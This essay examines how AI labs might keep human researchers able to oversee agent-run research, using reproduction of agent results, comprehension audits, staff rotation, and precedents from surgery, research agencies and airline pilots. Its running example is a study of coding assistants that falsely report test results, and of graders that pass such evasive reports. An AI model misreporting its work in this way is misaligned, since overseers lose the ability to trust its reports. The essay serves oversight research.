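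People also need a reason to follow the rule when breaking it would save them a week. Blekhman, in *You need to make AI guidelines for your lab*, describes PhD students who are under pressure to produce and see peers in other laboratories using AI freely. If a laboratory reserves work but promotes people for output, following the rule hurts their careers. Thurston's experience suggests that researchers will also want credit for their work. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) draws another lesson from his story: mathematicians choose problems for which they expect to find an audience that thinks as they do. Someone working alone on a question that an agent answered last week may have neither credit nor an audience. A human baseline offers more of both, because colleagues want to know the result whether the person or the agent does better.

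Managers will be tempted to give agents anything urgent and reserve for people only old or trivial problems that nobody needs solved. Such work can keep a researcher's debugging skills in use, but it gives her no practice at deciding what matters, and she will soon notice that nobody reads her results. A laboratory could instead draw reserved problems at random from its actual project list, or reserve a stage of every project so that no one has to choose which problems to reserve. If delay would be dangerous, agents can work on the same problem in parallel, as long as the researcher doesn't see their answer until she has her own.

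## Reproducing or explaining a share of AI results

Working on reserved problems doesn't expose researchers to the mistakes that agents make. Researchers encounter these mistakes when they try to reproduce an agent's finished result or explain it to someone who asks hard questions. The laboratory also learns whether the result holds up.

How much practice a researcher gets depends on what she has to do with an AI's result. Suppose an agent had run the study of dishonest coding assistants by itself and reported that honesty training cut false reports from 30 per cent to 12 per cent.

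### Rerunning, rebuilding and explaining

The researcher could rerun the agent's code on the agent's data to check what *REPRO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well AI agents check social science papers, calls computational reproducibility. This means that the original data still give results consistent with the paper's main findings. Rerunning would expose a number the agent had made up, or a program that works only on the agent's own machine. But it would give 12 per cent again, because the grader would pass the same evasive reports. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI tools for research, warn that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm, and rerunning alone would reproduce that error.

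She could instead rebuild the experiment from the agent's write-up, without using the code. She would then have to write her own grader and decide whether a report that never mentions the failed tests counts as honest. The agent had to decide this too, but may not have written down its choice. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) attributes failed replications to unstated choices of this kind, such as how to treat missing values or which cases to leave out. If she counts silence as dishonest, she will get about 25 per cent, and will need to read the transcripts to explain the gap between 25 and 12.

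A mismatch may come from a bug in her own program rather than a mistake by the agent. She has to compare the two programs to find where their results diverge, which is probably the most useful practice in the exercise.

Rebuilding a result may also teach things that no write-up contains. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that published papers leave out much of what working scientists know, including which approaches people tried and dropped. An experienced researcher can see that a result looks too clean without being able to say why. The paper uses this missing knowledge to explain what AI models trained on papers lack, and it focuses on natural science, with battery materials as its main example. A supervisor who knew research only through agents' papers would plausibly lack the same knowledge, though this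 is an inference from the paper's argument.

Explaining a result takes far less time than reproducing it. Someone who has studied the project asks the researcher why the comparison model got the same amount of training, or what the grader does when a run stops before the report. To answer, she needs to have read the code and thought about the design, but she doesn't have to write or debug anything. John Hewitt applies a smaller version of this check by requiring his students to be able to answer a first follow-up question without AI.

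| Demand | Skills it exercises most | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the agent's code | Handling software; comparing outputs with claims | Any error that the code repeats every time |
| Rebuilding from the description | Design, coding, debugging, interpretation | A flaw in the described design that she copies faithfully |
| Explaining to a questioner | Reading code; defending a design; stating its limits | Whatever the questioner doesn't ask about |

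### Teams that checked social science papers

In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams to compare how well people check research with and without AI. The teams tried to reproduce the numbers in published social science papers from the original materials, which is closer to rerunning than to rebuilding. They also looked for errors and proposed robustness checks, which are further analyses to see whether a finding survives reasonable changes in method.

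Some teams worked without AI, and others could use it as an assistant. In a third group, the AI-led teams, people gave an AI minimal guidance and let it do the checking.

| Comparison | Results successfully reproduced | Major errors found per team |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only against AI-assisted | About the same | 0.7 more |
| Human-only against AI-led | 57 percentage points more | 1.1 more |
| AI-assisted against AI-led | Substantially more | 0.4 more |

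The teams in which people did the work also outperformed AI-led teams at proposing thorough robustness checks (by 25 percentage points) and at carrying them out (by 33 points).

People with an AI assistant reproduced results as often as people without one, but they found 0.7 fewer serious errors. This gap matters most for a laboratory that wants its staff to check AI research. If AI assistance made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. Perhaps the assisted teams trusted the AI's reading of the code, or spent time on prompts that the other teams spent on the data. Either way, reproducing the numbers was a poor guide to whether a team had understood the analysis.

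The AI systems in this study are now badly out of date, since the working paper appeared in January 2025 and its models date from 2024 or earlier. AI-led teams reproduced at most 43 per cent of their results, because they trailed by 57 points and no team can exceed 100 per cent. By June 2026 a paper had appeared with the title *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for their own research projects. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the Brodeur study in 2026 as *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, but that ranking describes the older systems.

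So the experiment is good evidence that unaided people once caught serious errors that people using AI missed, but weak evidence that they still would. It measured how well people checked papers, and didn't test whether checking made them better researchers or kept them from getting worse. If agents now find more errors than people do, a human check adds less to the reliability of a result, and a laboratory would have to justify it mainly as practice. In that case, the researcher should do her first pass without AI, because she gets little practice at finding errors if AI points them out.

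### How long rebuilding takes

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how far people get when they rebuild machine-learning research. It is an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to rebuild 20 papers from a leading conference without seeing the original code. The researchers worked with each paper's authors to break it down into small requirements, 8,316 in total. Each requirement covers whether a piece of code is correct, whether an experiment ran, or whether a result matches the paper. The score is the share of requirements met, weighted by importance.

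PaperBench's human baseline came from eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people worked independently on each of four papers, and everyone was assigned papers they felt confident about. After a week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers that someone worked on for 48 hours, the best attempts averaged 41.4 per cent at that point. OpenAI's model o1 scored 26.6 per cent on the same papers.

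Strong researchers therefore could not rebuild even half of a typical paper in six full working days. An ordinary researcher working without AI would probably take longer, because these results were the best of three attempts and the participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. But the 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended. The scoring is also strict. Starace and colleagues would not expect even the papers' original code to get full marks, since it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

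The model wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but its score hardly improved after that. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still trying to understand the paper, and overtook the model only after 24 hours. Someone who gets one day to reproduce a paper may spend most of it reading.

A laboratory can make the task smaller by asking for one result instead of a whole paper. The papers in PaperBench also vary widely in size. The grading outline for a paper on how an alignment method makes models less toxic has 128 entries, while the longest outline has 2,551.

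Feedback is also expensive. In early trials, an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt to reproduce a paper. Starace and colleagues built an AI grader that costs about $66 per attempt but is less accurate than an expert. When a laboratory rebuilds its own agents' work, a researcher can get feedback more cheaply by opening the agent's code after she finishes and tracing each difference.

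Agents have also improved at this task. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) ran newer agents on the full benchmark. They scored between 45 and 61 per cent on one of the 20 papers, which is about a statistical method. These scores can't be compared directly with the human average on three papers, but people have probably lost the lead they had in 2025.

People can rebuild only a small sample of what AI agents produce. Kong and colleagues describe FARS, an automated research system that ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers, or one every 2.3 hours. Someone who spent 48 hours over six days rebuilding one paper would get less than halfway through it, while such a system would write more than 60 papers in the same six days.

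### How a comprehension audit works

Explaining results takes less effort than reproducing them, so researchers can do it for more of the work. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed a formal version of this practice for the leading AI companies. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, and the company would stop using the research if nobody could explain it.

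1. **Selection.** Auditors with access to the company's code and records follow its research and choose a "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. It may consist of hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it. The auditors draw some contributions at random and pick others because they are important or because there are signs that nobody read them.
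2. **Preparation.** The auditors study the design, code and results and draw up questions, without telling the team. They may drop a contribution at this stage if the risk looks low or the records show that people were closely involved, but they must go ahead with the ones they drew at random.
3. **Meeting.** The team gets short notice, so that its members can't learn the work after the fact. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts up to about ninety minutes. People may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or produce answers, and they must say so if they learned something only after the work was finished.
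4. **Grades.** The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They expect a thorough understanding of the design, the behaviour of the code and the way the team reached its decisions, but only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.
5. **Consequences.** A conditional pass comes with a deadline for filling the gap. After a failure, the company may not release any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw what it released. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force while the board decides.

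Bodkin and colleagues don't want failures to affect anyone's performance review, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to cram or cheat.

The supervisor who approved the 12 per cent might well fail if an auditor merely asked her how the grader treats a report that never mentions the tests. But she could pass if she knew the answer and had wrongly judged that it didn't matter, because under the grading rules errors of scientific judgement lead to advice, not failure. The rules are also stricter about design and code than about what results mean, although Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the errors that are hardest to detect to be in interpretation.

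An oral examination could also reward fluent talk of the kind that let Harry Collins pass for a gravitational-wave physicist. Auditors would ask about particular lines of code and decisions, which should be harder to bluff about than a field in general. Still, a supervisor could pass by reading carefully and asking colleagues, even if they hadn't debugged anything for a year.

The audit has another weakness as a form of practice. It requires only one person on the team to be able to answer each important question, so the same two engineers could answer every time while everyone else's skills lapsed. The rule is sensible if the aim is to make sure that somebody understands the work, since no one can know everything about a large project.

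Bodkin and colleagues see the audits mainly as a way to detect lost understanding. They also expect staff to try harder to understand their work if an auditor may ask about it. As support, they cite a 1996 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. That study is evidence about effort, and nobody has measured whether audits preserve skill. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the audits haven't been tried in practice and that the grading rules need refinement.

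The proposed pilot would run 22 audits over three months, with two full-time auditors and no binding consequences. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. The auditors would first grade separately, and one criterion for success is that they agree at least 90 per cent of the time. If they found no gaps, though, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy.

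### Checking individuals without AI

In the position paper *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) proposed something closer to a test of each person. They argue that anyone who oversees AI work has to stay above a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding needed for meaningful oversight. A person above it can find faults in a plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it, and recognise when the work should stop. In their view, strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for the loss of another.

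Organisations would run short periodic checks without AI help to find out who has fallen below the threshold. For software engineers, Lin and colleagues suggest diagnosing a bug that the examiner has planted, tracing the cause of a past failure, or justifying an extension to a program before writing it. Someone who did badly would get time to practise or would work with less automation for a while. If nothing helped, the organisation would have to hand the responsibility to others.

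These checks have an advantage over comprehension audits for keeping individuals in practice, because a colleague can't answer for the person being tested and finding a planted bug takes more than talking about the code. But Lin and colleagues don't ask people to remain able to do the whole job by hand. They think a programmer may forget a language's syntax as long as she can reason about how the program might fail. They assume she can keep one ability after losing the other, which is doubtful for the same reason that it's doubtful a supervisor can stay good at reading code without writing any.

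They also don't say what score marks the threshold, and they haven't tested the checks on anyone. Their claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly is hard to assess. Experiments on skill decay mostly find that skills decline gradually on average, but this could still look sudden from outside if routine work went smoothly for months and then a hard case arrived that nobody could handle.

Lin and colleagues warn that people under pressure to produce will turn any such exercise into box-ticking. Written prompts are especially easy to satisfy with stock phrases. Finding a planted bug is harder to fake, as long as the examiners keep changing the bug.

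### How many results to check

Auditors who want to know whether people have stopped understanding their work don't need to examine everything. Suppose that a fraction f of all results would fail an audit and that the auditors examine n of them. Each has a chance of 1 − f of passing. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For this to be at least p,

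(1 − f)^n ≤ 1 − p

Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that ln(1 − f) is negative, so that dividing by it reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

The auditors round the answer up to a whole number. If 5 per cent of results would fail and they want a 90 per cent chance of finding one, they need ln 0.10 / ln 0.95 = 44.9, or 45 audits. If 25 per cent would fail, they need ln 0.10 / ln 0.75 = 8.004, which rounds up to 9, though 8 would do almost exactly as well. Bodkin and colleagues give these figures:

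| Share of results that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

One proposal is to run about 17 audits a quarter, which would almost certainly reveal a widespread loss of understanding. Detecting rarer failures would require many more random audits, so the proposal relies on warning signs to decide where to look for them.

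The assumption of independence matters. Suppose a company has 20 teams of equal size, and one understands none of its work while the other 19 understand all of theirs. The failure rate is 5 per cent, and 45 audits drawn at random from the whole company have a 90 per cent chance of finding a failure. But if the auditors save effort by choosing nine teams at random and auditing five results in each, they will find a failure only if they visit the bad team, which has a 9 in 20, or 45 per cent, chance of being chosen.

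The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they notice only half, a true failure rate of 5 per cent appears to them as 2.5 per cent, and they need 91 audits instead of 45. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most planted errors, so half may be optimistic, at least when auditors are checking a paper for errors.

The sample-size formula doesn't include the number of staff, so each researcher gets less practice in a larger laboratory. With four people at each meeting, 17 audits a quarter provide 68 places. In a laboratory with 200 researchers, each person would attend a ninety-minute meeting about once every nine months. With 1,000 researchers, the audits would be just as good at revealing a 25 per cent failure rate, but each person would attend only about once every three and a half years. Rebuilding would have the same problem if the laboratory used the same formula.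 If 200 researchers shared 45 rebuilds a quarter, each would do one about every 13 months.

The prospect of an audit could still influence everyone, as the chance of a tax inspection does, and Bodkin and colleagues hope it will. It might get people to read their agents' code, but it would give them no experience of writing or debugging their own.

A laboratory that wants its researchers to get practice has to base the number of rebuilds on the number of researchers. If each of 200 researchers rebuilt one randomly chosen result every quarter, the laboratory would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure that quarter even if only 2.3 per cent of results were faulty, provided that the researchers recognised the faults. At 48 hours each, the rebuilds would take about a tenth of each researcher's working time, so most would have to cover a single result rather than a whole paper.

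## Rotating staff between oversight and experiments

Under rotation, people who review AI research would periodically return to running experiments, and experimenters would take turns at review. This would change a researcher's job for longer than rebuilding an agent's result, which takes her away from supervising for only a few days.

- Long rotations: a reviewer joins an experimental team for three to six months every year or two, and someone from that team takes her place.
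- Split weeks: she reviews for four days and runs her own experiment on the fifth.
- Fixed terms: she reviews for a few years and then leaves the role, and an active researcher succeeds her.

A fixed term in oversight limits how far a person's research skills can fade before someone with more recent practice takes over, but it does nothing to maintain those skills. It therefore depends on a supply of people who still do research. The precedents for all of these arrangements come from outside alignment research, and keeping people in practice was rarely the main reason for them.

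### Fixed terms at two American research agencies

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) borrows many of its programme directors from universities. These "rotators" can serve for up to four years while remaining university employees. Programme directors decide which research proposals to fund after panels of outside experts have assessed them. NSF uses rotators to bring in talent and strengthen its ties with researchers.

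NSF's inspector general, Allison Lerner, told Congress in *Is NSF Properly Managing its Rotating Staff?* (2015) that rotators held about 31 per cent of programme director positions in August 2012. Her office found that the 184 rotators it examined cost $6.7 million a year more than permanent staff would have, or over $36,000 each. Most of the extra money went on matching university salaries and on living expenses near Washington. Lerner also described almost constant turnover, and newcomers who knew their science but generally not how a federal agency works. A laboratory that rotated its own staff would not have to match outside salaries or pay living expenses, but it would still have frequent turnover and newcomers with a lot to learn.

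Lerner said that rotators' up-to-date research experience improved funding decisions, but her office found no sign that anyone at NSF was responsible for measuring rotators' effect on the agency. Three years later, GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors, said that rotators' contribution was hard to evaluate because they work on the same projects as permanent staff. NSF's *IPA Rotator Study* (2022) credits them with making the workforce more diverse and deepening ties with institutions. Hoenen and Kolympiris, in *The value of insiders as mentors*, found that rotators' junior colleagues benefited after the rotators returned to their home institutions. These benefits don't show that a rotator chooses better projects than a permanent official who left research ten years ago.

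NSF seems to think rotation suits some jobs better than others. In 2016 it was considering new ways of hiring so it could rely less on rotators for executive posts, according to Ambrose's *NSF Reviewing Use of Rotating Scientists, May Seek New Hiring Authorities* (2016).

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military technology, also limits how long its programme managers can stay. It appoints them for two years and may extend this to four, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*. *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016) describes usual stays of four or five years, and one office director put annual turnover at 25 per cent. Managers' identity badges show their leaving date.

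DARPA limits how long staff stay mainly to create urgency, since people who will soon leave try to get something done first. Newcomers also bring new ideas and have no loyalty to their predecessors' projects, so they find it easier to stop the ones that aren't working. The agency even sees a benefit in forgetting, because long-serving staff may cite an old failure as proof that something is impossible when new tools have made it feasible.

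DARPA points to its record, which includes early work on the internet and stealth aircraft. But the agency also gives its managers unusual freedom and plenty of money, so its successes don't show how much the short terms contributed. Forgetting is also riskier for people who check safety research. If the reviewer who once found that a grader was passing empty reports as honest has left, her successor may approve a grader with the same bug.

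### Splitting each person's time

NSF's temporary and permanent staff can also keep up their own research while they work there. When Lerner's office audited this scheme in 2012, staff could use up to 50 of their 250 working days a year for it. Travel for the 314 people who took part in 2010 cost $1.8 million, about $5,700 each. The auditors found that NSF had not identified the scheme's goals or quantified its expected benefits, so a laboratory can learn from the 50-day limit how much time one agency would allow, but little about how much practice people need.

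Google's site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running, are supposed to spend no more than half their time on operations, which includes answering alerts and doing routine manual work. They spend the rest on engineering projects. Google's *Eliminating Toil* explains that routine work tends to expand until it fills everyone's time. The projects automate this work so that a service can grow without needing proportionally more staff. In quarterly surveys, engineers reported spending an average of about 33 per cent of their time on routine work, though some reported 80 per cent and others none.

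Google set this cap because it wants engineers to automate work that is manual, repetitive and within a machine's ability. The cap is often a tempting model for alignment research, with supervision of agents in the place of operations, but there the purpose would be to keep researchers running experiments. A growing part of that work now fits Google's description, and by Google's reasoning a laboratory should hand that part to agents and let its staff forget how to do it.

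A less famous Google rule, described in *Being On-Call*, is closer to what a laboratory needs. Teams should be small enough for every engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter. Engineers who spend too long away from the running system become overconfident or underconfident, and nobody discovers the gaps in their knowledge until something breaks. Licensed reactor operators must likewise work a minimum number of hours on shift.

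This minimum limits the size of a team. If two engineers are on call each week, a 13-week quarter has 26 week-long shifts, enough for at most 26 members to be on call once each, or 13 to be on call twice. Google also wants nobody on call for more than 25% of the time, which requires at least eight members. A laboratory's rotation would be limited in the same way. If its experimental teams could take four returning reviewers at a time, for six months each, they would have eight places a year, and 40 reviewers would each get a turn only once every five years.

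Google surveys how its engineers spend their time, but *Being On-Call* gives no measurements of whether a shift or two a quarter prevents gaps in knowledge. The rule is an existing practice based on the company's experience.

Google also runs long rotations. *Adventures in SRE-land* (Newson, 2016) describes one that moves product developers into reliability work for six months so that more of them understand what it takes to run a large service. About half chose to stay. A laboratory might be pleased if half the experimenters it rotated into review stayed there, but a review team could not easily lose half the people it sent back to experiments.

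### How much practice surgeons need

Surgery offers more evidence on how much hands-on work is enough, because hospitals record how often surgeons operate and how many patients die. In *Surgeon Volume and Operative Mortality in the United States* (2003), John Birkmeyer and colleagues studied about 474,000 older patients who had one of eight major operations. For all eight, patients were more likely to die if their surgeon rarely performed the operation. When part of the pancreas was removed, the odds of death were about 3.6 times as high with low-volume surgeons as with high-volume ones, compared with about 1.2 times as high when part of a lung was removed.

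In 2015 three American hospital systems announced minimums based on such findings, including five pancreatic cancer operations a year for each surgeon. But the large difference between pancreatic and lung surgery suggests that no single number would suit every operation, let alone every research skill.

Surgeons may also operate more often because they are more skilled. Suppose practice makes no difference, and 2 per cent of one surgeon's patients die compared with 6 per cent of another's. Other doctors notice, and send 80 patients a year to the first surgeon and 20 to the second. The busier surgeon will have the lower death rate, but if the hospital moved 40 of the first surgeon's patients to the second, it would expect 2.4 deaths among them instead of 0.8. Surgeons who operate often may also work in hospitals with better nursing and intensive care.

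Researchers have tried to separate practice from talent by following the same surgeons over time. Jason Hockenberry and Lorens Helmchen (2014) examined about 56,000 heart bypass operations by 188 surgeons in Pennsylvania. Each extra day since a surgeon had last operated raised the patient's risk of dying in hospital by up to 0.067 percentage points, or about 2.4 per cent of the average risk. Talent can hardly explain this, since it doesn't change over a few days. But patients operated on just after a surgeon's break may differ from other patients in unrecorded ways.

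Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons who worked at more than one hospital. Surgeons did better at a hospital when they had recently operated there more often, but operating more often elsewhere made no clear difference. Part of the benefit seems to have come from knowing a particular team and its equipment. A reviewer who spends one day a week on her own small experiment may similarly learn little about the systems she oversees, so she might do better to join one of the teams whose work she reviews.

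For a laboratory, the surgical evidence weakly favours frequent practice over long rotations with long gaps between them. It also suggests that the laboratory's own records could be misleading. If reviewers who still run experiments catch more errors, they may have kept running experiments because they were already good at it. To check whether the practice itself improves reviewing, the laboratory could choose at random who rotates first and test everyone's reviewing before and after the first group's turn.

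### Handovers

The shorter the rotation, the larger the share of it staff spend settling in. Bodkin and colleagues expect outside auditors to need about two weeks to learn their way around an AI company. If a reviewer needed two weeks to settle into an experimental team and another two to catch up when she returned, she would lose 31 per cent of a three-month rotation but only 15 per cent of a six-month one.

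Two weeks may be far too little time to take over an experiment. When an expert on an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give the remaining contributors about two months to understand it well enough to continue. A reviewer who needed that long would spend two-thirds of a three-month rotation catching up. Split weeks avoid these handovers, but a weekly day of experiments is easy to cancel when a release is close, and the reviewer may spend much of each day remembering where she stopped.

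If terms are very short, there may be nobody who has seen a project through. Acquisition Talk's *The problem of program manager tenure in DoD* (2023) reports that managers of major American weapons programmes had served an average of only 17 months by 2008, less than half the time it took to develop a weapon. Congress had ordered four-year tours in 1984, but tenure still fell to less than two years. The 20 division heads in the navy's nuclear reactor programme averaged 20 years of technical experience. Alignment projects are usually much shorter than weapons programmes, so a reviewer could serve for two years and still see many of them finished. She should probably not rotate in the middle of a safety assessment that only she understands.

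DARPA accepts some of this loss. Its *Our Research* warns that managers of finished programmes may no longer be available to answer questions about them. DARPA keeps long-term work going through what *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* calls "multigenerational programs", in which a new programme builds on promising results from an earlier one. A laboratory that rotates its own staff loses less, because it can still ask a former reviewer why she rejected something last year.

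### Reviewing a former team

In their proposal for comprehension audits, Bodkin and colleagues want new auditors to examine each team from time to time, but they don't explain why. In financial auditing, the usual worry is that auditors grow too familiar with the client, and American law requires a public company's lead auditor to step aside after five years. Bodkin and colleagues also suggest that if a company runs the audits internally, researchers could rotate into the audit team, bringing their knowledge of the field.

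A researcher who rotates into oversight will sooner or later have to review work by her former colleagues, and one case at NSF shows how badly an organisation can handle that. A rotator who arrived in March 2012 recommended funding for a project after writing a letter in support of it. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015) records that the agency's ethics official recommended ending her assignment. Before receiving an independent assessment, her supervisor told management that he saw no reason to doubt her impartiality. The independent reviewer saw little justification for the award.

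NSF also imposes a one-year cooling-off period, during which former rotators may not discuss their own proposals with its staff. Soon after this rotator left, her institution applied for $14 million for a project she would lead. Someone had created a new identification number for her, so the system showed no warning. Lerner stressed that these events concerned one rotator in one division, and they are weak evidence of how common such conflicts are.

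In a laboratory, loyalty and pride would bias reviewers more than money would. A reviewer might defend an experiment because she helped design it, or go easy on a team she expects to rejoin. Bodkin and colleagues require auditors to withdraw if they had a meaningful role in the work as contributors or supervisors. This rule covers her past work but not the team she is about to join, and it excludes the person who knows the code best. The laboratory could let her tell the other reviewers where to look for problems and leave the decision to them.

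### When agents run the experiments

All of these arrangements depend on the people on the experimental side getting practice. At NSF, a rotator arrives from a university where she may have spent years doing research. If a laboratory sends a reviewer to a team that leaves most of its experiments to agents, she may spend six months writing instructions and reading summaries, much as she did before. Anthropic rates AI as already doing a large part of most research and development tasks at the company.

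She would still see how the current agents fail and which shortcuts her colleagues take when they are busy, which would help her judge their work later. But she would get little practice at finding bugs or reading transcripts unless the team set those tasks aside for her. Before she arrives, she and the team could agree, for example, that she will write one grader herself and read the raw outputs of every experiment she joins before the agent's summary.

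Fixed terms have a harder problem because they rely on bringing in reviewers who have recently done research by hand, and every laboratory that automates its experiments reduces the number of such people. Universities and smaller nonprofits may supply them for a while, as universities do for NSF, but a new reviewer whose agents have always run her experiments would bring no more hands-on experience than the one she replaced.

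## How airline pilots are kept in practice

Long before AI laboratories did, airlines had to keep people good at work that machines usually do. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, estimated that pilots use automated systems 90 per cent of the time, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Nobody had checked this estimate across the industry. Pilots still have to take over when automation fails, so federal rules require them to practise and bar them from duty if they don't.

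### What American pilots have to do

The US federal regulation *Pilot qualification* (eCFR) allows pilots to fly an airliner only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, in the past 90 days. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three more, observed by a check pilot, who is authorised to test other pilots. One take-off must include a simulated engine failure, and one landing must follow an instrument approach in the worst visibility the airline is allowed to land in. The check pilot can require more manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is fit to fly. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes this as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights.

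The rule sets no minimum for flying by hand between take-off and landing, navigating without a computer, or working out which instrument has failed. Other rules cover some of these skills.

| Requirement | How often | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Recent experience | Every 90 days | Three take-offs and landings |
| Proficiency check for captains | Every 12 months, plus another check or a simulator course within 6 months | A test of normal and emergency flying |
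| Extended envelope training | Every 24 months, or 36 for bounced landings | Flying by hand at low speed and with false airspeed readings; recovering from stalls and upsets |

The intervals for captains come from *Proficiency checks*, LegalFix's copy of the rule. First officers have longer intervals. Pilots who fail a check may not fly for the airline until they pass. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, a check can also replace recurrent flight training, so some of a pilot's compulsory practice may be a test.

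The "envelope" in eCFR's *Pilots* is the range of speeds and attitudes in which an aircraft normally flies. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. In an upset, the aircraft pitches or rolls far beyond what the pilots intended. Pilots cannot safely practise either in an airliner, so they learn to recover in a simulator, where an instructor guides them through a full stall.

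Most large American airlines train their pilots under the Advanced Qualification Program, which lets them replace parts of the standard training with their own. An airline lists the tasks its pilots perform, records how well they do them and gives the FAA the results without names. If many pilots fly poor approaches after an engine failure, the airline can spend more time on those approaches and less on tasks everyone does well. The program also includes a "first look", in which pilots attempt chosen tasks before any briefing or practice, so the airline can see how much skill they have lost since their last session.

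The standard rules also depend partly on results. Trainees who pass their flight check early can skip the remaining hours of flight training, but according to the eCFR, an airline loses this option at any base where the FAA finds that 20 per cent of these early checks failed over the previous six months.

### Two crashes and the FAA's response

In February 2009 the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 let their aircraft become too slow as they approached Buffalo, New York. The control column shook to warn of a stall. The captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it, and 50 people died. That June, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

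In both crashes, the crew failed mainly to understand what the aircraft was doing, since lowering the nose takes little manual skill. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) instead cites the crashes as cases of poor manual flying due to a lack of recent practice and training. But the Air France co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with false airspeed readings, so they had no such skill to lose. American investigators concluded that the Colgan crew's mistakes showed the need for training in monitoring (watching the flight path, the instruments and the other pilot's actions). The airline's teamwork course had not taught this.

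In January 2013 the FAA sent airlines a safety alert that encouraged more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, and it issued another in 2017. Airlines did not have to follow either alert. *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), a binding FAA rule, introduced extended envelope training but gave airlines until March 2019 to comply, ten years after the Colgan crash. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, reports that the rule added only 30 minutes to recurrent classroom training.

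The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, to see how they kept up pilots' manual skill. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of those two allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew there. None of the nine specified in their initial simulator programmes how much time pilots had to spend flying manually. The auditors wanted the FAA to define measures that airlines could use to test pilots' monitoring. The FAA agreed to describe pilots' monitoring duties but would not base training on such measures.

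The FAA's later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers manual flying, monitoring and the use of automation together. Werfelman (2022) reported in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* that the draft suggested more opportunities for manual flying. The published guidance recommends practices but doesn't require airlines to adopt them. As of mid-2026, the FAA had last amended its binding rules on recent experience and on extended envelope training in June 2024.

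### Inside a simulator session

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The research session had the same main parts as an airline simulator session.

It began in a briefing room, where the pilots answered questions about their training and recent practice. The researchers told the pilots that they would do all the flying themselves. A co-pilot working with the researchers would carry out routine tasks on request but not point out problems or suggest solutions. The flights used Memphis airport, where most of the pilots had never flown, so that they could not rely on memory.

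The researchers then introduced three instrument failures. They had switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments without telling the pilots. First they made the pilot's own altimeter show the wrong height while the other altimeters worked normally. Next they did the same with the heading indicator. Finally they blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so that every speed reading in the cockpit was wrong, much as happened on Air France 447.

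For each failure, the researchers recorded whether the pilot mentioned a problem, compared other instruments, stayed on the assigned height or heading, and identified the fault, because a single pass or fail would have hidden where pilots went wrong. All 16 pilots noticed something odd about the altimeter, but only 11 compared it with the other instruments. Twelve followed it more than 300 feet from their assigned height, including all five who made no comparison.

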